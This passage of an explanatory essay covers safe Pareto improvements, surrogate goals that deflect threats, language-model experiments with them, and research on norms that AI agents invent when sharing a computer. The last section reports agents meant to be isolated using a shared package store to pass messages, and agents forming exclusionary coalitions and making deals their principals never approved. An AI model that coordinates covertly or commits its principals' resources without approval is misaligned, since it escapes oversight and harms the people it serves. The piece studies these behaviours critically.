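The second assumption is reasonable for ideal players but doubtful for current language models. In the experiments described earlier, some models cooperated more or less when only the size of the payoffs or the story around them changed. If a representative demanded the desert more often because no army was involved, the guarantee would no longer hold.

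The method also needs a harmless outcome to replace the clash, and many games have none. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how payments between the parties can help. In one of their games, each side loses 9 in a clash, while a side that dares when the other swerves gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. The players commit to act on the result of choices they first make on paper. If the paper result is a clash, they use a weighted lottery between really clashing and both swerving, which is worth −2 to each on average. If one side wins on paper, the second player concedes completely, whichever side won, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The first player then pays the second player 3 if the first player won on paper and 5 if it lost. The winner still gets 5, and the loser gets 3 instead of 1. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially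 more common and larger.

### Redirecting a threat

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and adopts a strong new aversion to platinum spheres 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make one of these spheres. The victim may still hand over money, but if the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

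*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more commercial example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business unless the business's agent leaves the local market. The owner has told the agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the adverts, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead.

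Suppose leaving the market would cost the business $300 and earn the rival $300, and the adverts would cost the business $1,000 in sales. The agent gives in to 40 per cent of threats, and the rival always carries out a threat that fails:

| | Threat to run adverts | Threat to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent gives in | 40% | 40% |
| Rival's average gain | 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 | 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 |
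| Business's average loss | 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 1,000 = $720 | 0.4 × 300 = $120 |

The rival does equally well either way, and the business saves $600 on average. The surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion, since the business still gives up the market as often as before.

Because the rival is indifferent between adverts and burning money, it might still choose the adverts. DiGiovanni suggests making the substitute, burning money, very slightly more attractive to the rival. For example, the agent could be as likely to give in to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat of adverts costing $101, so that the rival saves a dollar by burning money instead.

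### Caring too much or too little about the substitute

The example works only if the agent responds to both threats in nearly the same way. If the agent gives in to only 20 per cent of threats to burn money, the rival loses $20 on average by making them and goes back to threatening to run adverts. The business is then no better off than without the surrogate goal.

The owner might respond by making the agent more stubborn about adverts as well. Baumann warns that if a change makes threats less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish it. They would target something the victim really cares about, because only that could deter the change.

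If the agent cares too much about burned money, it attracts more threats. A threat is profitable when

p × 300 > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the agent gives in and c is the cost of carrying out the threat. With p at 40 per cent, threats are profitable if they cost less than $200 to carry out. At 60 per cent, the limit is $450. The original rival's average gain rises from $60 to $140, and others who would not have bothered now have a reason to threaten the business too.

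An agent that cares about burned money in general may also waste effort preventing it when nobody has made a threat. To avoid this, Baumann chose a sphere so specific that it almost never occurs naturally. The goal could instead take effect only when somebody makes a threat, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann considers difficult.

A substitute that is balanced against the real target may not stay balanced, since better mining could make platinum spheres cheaper to produce. Even without that change, a threatener may prefer threatening to make spheres because death threats are illegal. Threateners also differ in what each threat would cost them, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides usually lack full information about these costs. A good substitute therefore closely resembles the real target in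 cost and difficulty. For example, burning $100 is a better match for spending $100 on adverts than making a platinum sphere would be.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios and then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers compared three main methods:

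1. Prompting. The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer threats to burn money with the responses that a model had given to the matching ordinary threats.
3. A three-step scaffold. One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as the ordinary threat. A third, in a fresh context, asks for a response to the rewritten version.

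The fresh context matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model's context in the third step contains only an ordinary threat, and the model responds as it normally would.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. For each scenario, they took the difference between how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the altered model gave in to the surrogate threat, then squared it to get a score. If the rates were 40 and 50 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.1² = 0.01. They then averaged the scores, correcting for sampling error. A low average means the rates match closely, whether the models give in often or rarely.

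They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn although nobody was using it as a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. Here the surrogate goal should have no effect:

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
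| Three-step scaffold | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

Fine-tuning and the scaffold left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. Neither made the models more likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They also had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not hurt GPT-4 in the same way. The researchers favour the scaffold because it had the fewest side effects.

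The scaffold failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite the threats so often that the researchers got responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models' usual behaviour was also partly due to the prompts. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers adjusted the prompts until the responses varied sensibly.

All the models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably follow the simple prompt better. More importantly, nobody played the threatener. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one, but it doesn't show that a rival's agent would notice this and choose the harmless threat.

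### Whether the other side would believe it and agree

A rival has no reason to redirect its threat to a surrogate goal unless it believes that threatening that goal will work. The three-step scaffold would usually run on the owner's computers, where a rival can't see it and the owner could switch it off. An owner who has adopted a surrogate goal even has a reason to hide it, because publicizing it attracts threats against it.

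Baumann replies that AI systems may eventually be able to simulate one another faithfully, and that developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start. If the rival still doesn't believe in the goal, it makes the same threat it would have made anyway. DiGiovanni adds that checking an agent's goal may be simpler than checking how it would have behaved in other circumstances, which some safe Pareto improvements require. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether this is right. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the event, which may be easier to arrange.

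Even with perfect verification, each side needs its own reason to take part. The arrangement is better for everyone if everyone adopts it, but an agent may fear that its counterpart will use the extra safety to bargain harder. Two agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements and end up fighting over which to adopt.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses these problems with renegotiation. Agents bargain as they normally would and switch to an outcome they both prefer only if they clash. According to DiGiovanni, the work gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part, and its fallback leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the 60 per cent example, conceding is worth 40, so each side would get at least 40 after a clash instead of 10.

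One condition is that agents don't expect counterparts to punish them for offering the fallback. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this needs more work, because one of the proposed algorithms offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The results also assume agents commit independently, without seeing each other's choices first.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. With a fallback of exactly 40, locking in a demand for 60 is never worse than staying flexible, and it is better whenever the counterpart might be flexible. Two agents that reason this way will both lock in and get 40 each. Without the fallback, they would each lock in a quarter of the time and average 47.5. With the fallback, they would average about 49.4 if they kept locking in at that rate. The fallback therefore helps only if it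 doesn't change what the agents demand.

DiGiovanni's answer is to require this, and the requirement has two versions. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would if its counterpart had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as it would if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that locks in 60 because it expects any conflict to be mild could meet the first condition, provided its demand doesn't depend on what the counterpart actually does, but it fails the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter version is necessary, though this example suggests that it sometimes is.

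DiGiovanni suggests that it may matter whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after the demands are set. An agent that sets the demands after the goal is adopted still cares about the threats it will face, but whoever sets them beforehand may already be counting on the threats being harmless.

This reasoning is almost entirely theoretical so far. DiGiovanni expects very advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier systems or their developers will make hasty commitments that rule out these improvements. Current models are little help because, in the center's experience, they mostly reason poorly about the subject even with plenty of background material.

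### Norms that agents form themselves

Agents that share a resource for long enough also make up their own rules. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board. The agents invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

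To study this in a controlled experiment, the researchers had five coding agents share one computer. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy it could run but not take apart. It could make progress only while it had the computer, and in the basic version it had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits. Before each session, the agents bid for places in the queue, explained their requests and voted on an order. They could also exchange private messages. They worked through up to four tasks, writing a report after each.

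The instructions made bids the main basis for deciding who went first, but some agents added rules of their own. They traded favours, took turns, and cited earlier decisions as precedents. One kept a promise that put it at a disadvantage, reasoning that a commitment has to hold even then.

Other models classified what happened in each round of negotiation. The table gives the share of rounds with each behaviour during a single task. The last column covers four smaller or older models, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b:

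| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning or trading favours | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% | 0–4% |
| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 30% | 10% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Coalition shutting others out | 2% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Letting the shortest job go first | 44% | 32% | 26% | 50% | 14–41% |

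The weaker models relied on standard scheduling rules, while the stronger ones built relationships. When GLM-5.3 could not remember earlier rounds, favours, coalitions and concern for reputation all disappeared.

Tile contracts in CT-Bench held because a program enforced them. The SCARCE agents could rely only on memory and reputation, and some of their arrangements broke down into bidding wars late in a run. The reports the researchers designed to follow each task may have contributed, since they encouraged agents to drop any strategy that hadn't finished the work.

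The agents' own rules can also undermine the rules their operators chose. Two bidders that take turns may be avoiding a pointless contest, but when companies do this in a public auction, it is bid rigging. An agent that gives up its place to keep a promise uses its principal's time on a deal the principal never approved, much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents did when they settled their dispute with a speed contest. If stronger agents form coalitions that cheaper ones can't join, people with cheaper agents may wait longer for the computer.

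Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these norms helped or hurt the group as a whole. To find out, they would need to compare the agents' missed deadlines and finished work under these norms with the same agents' results when a central scheduler assigns the time.
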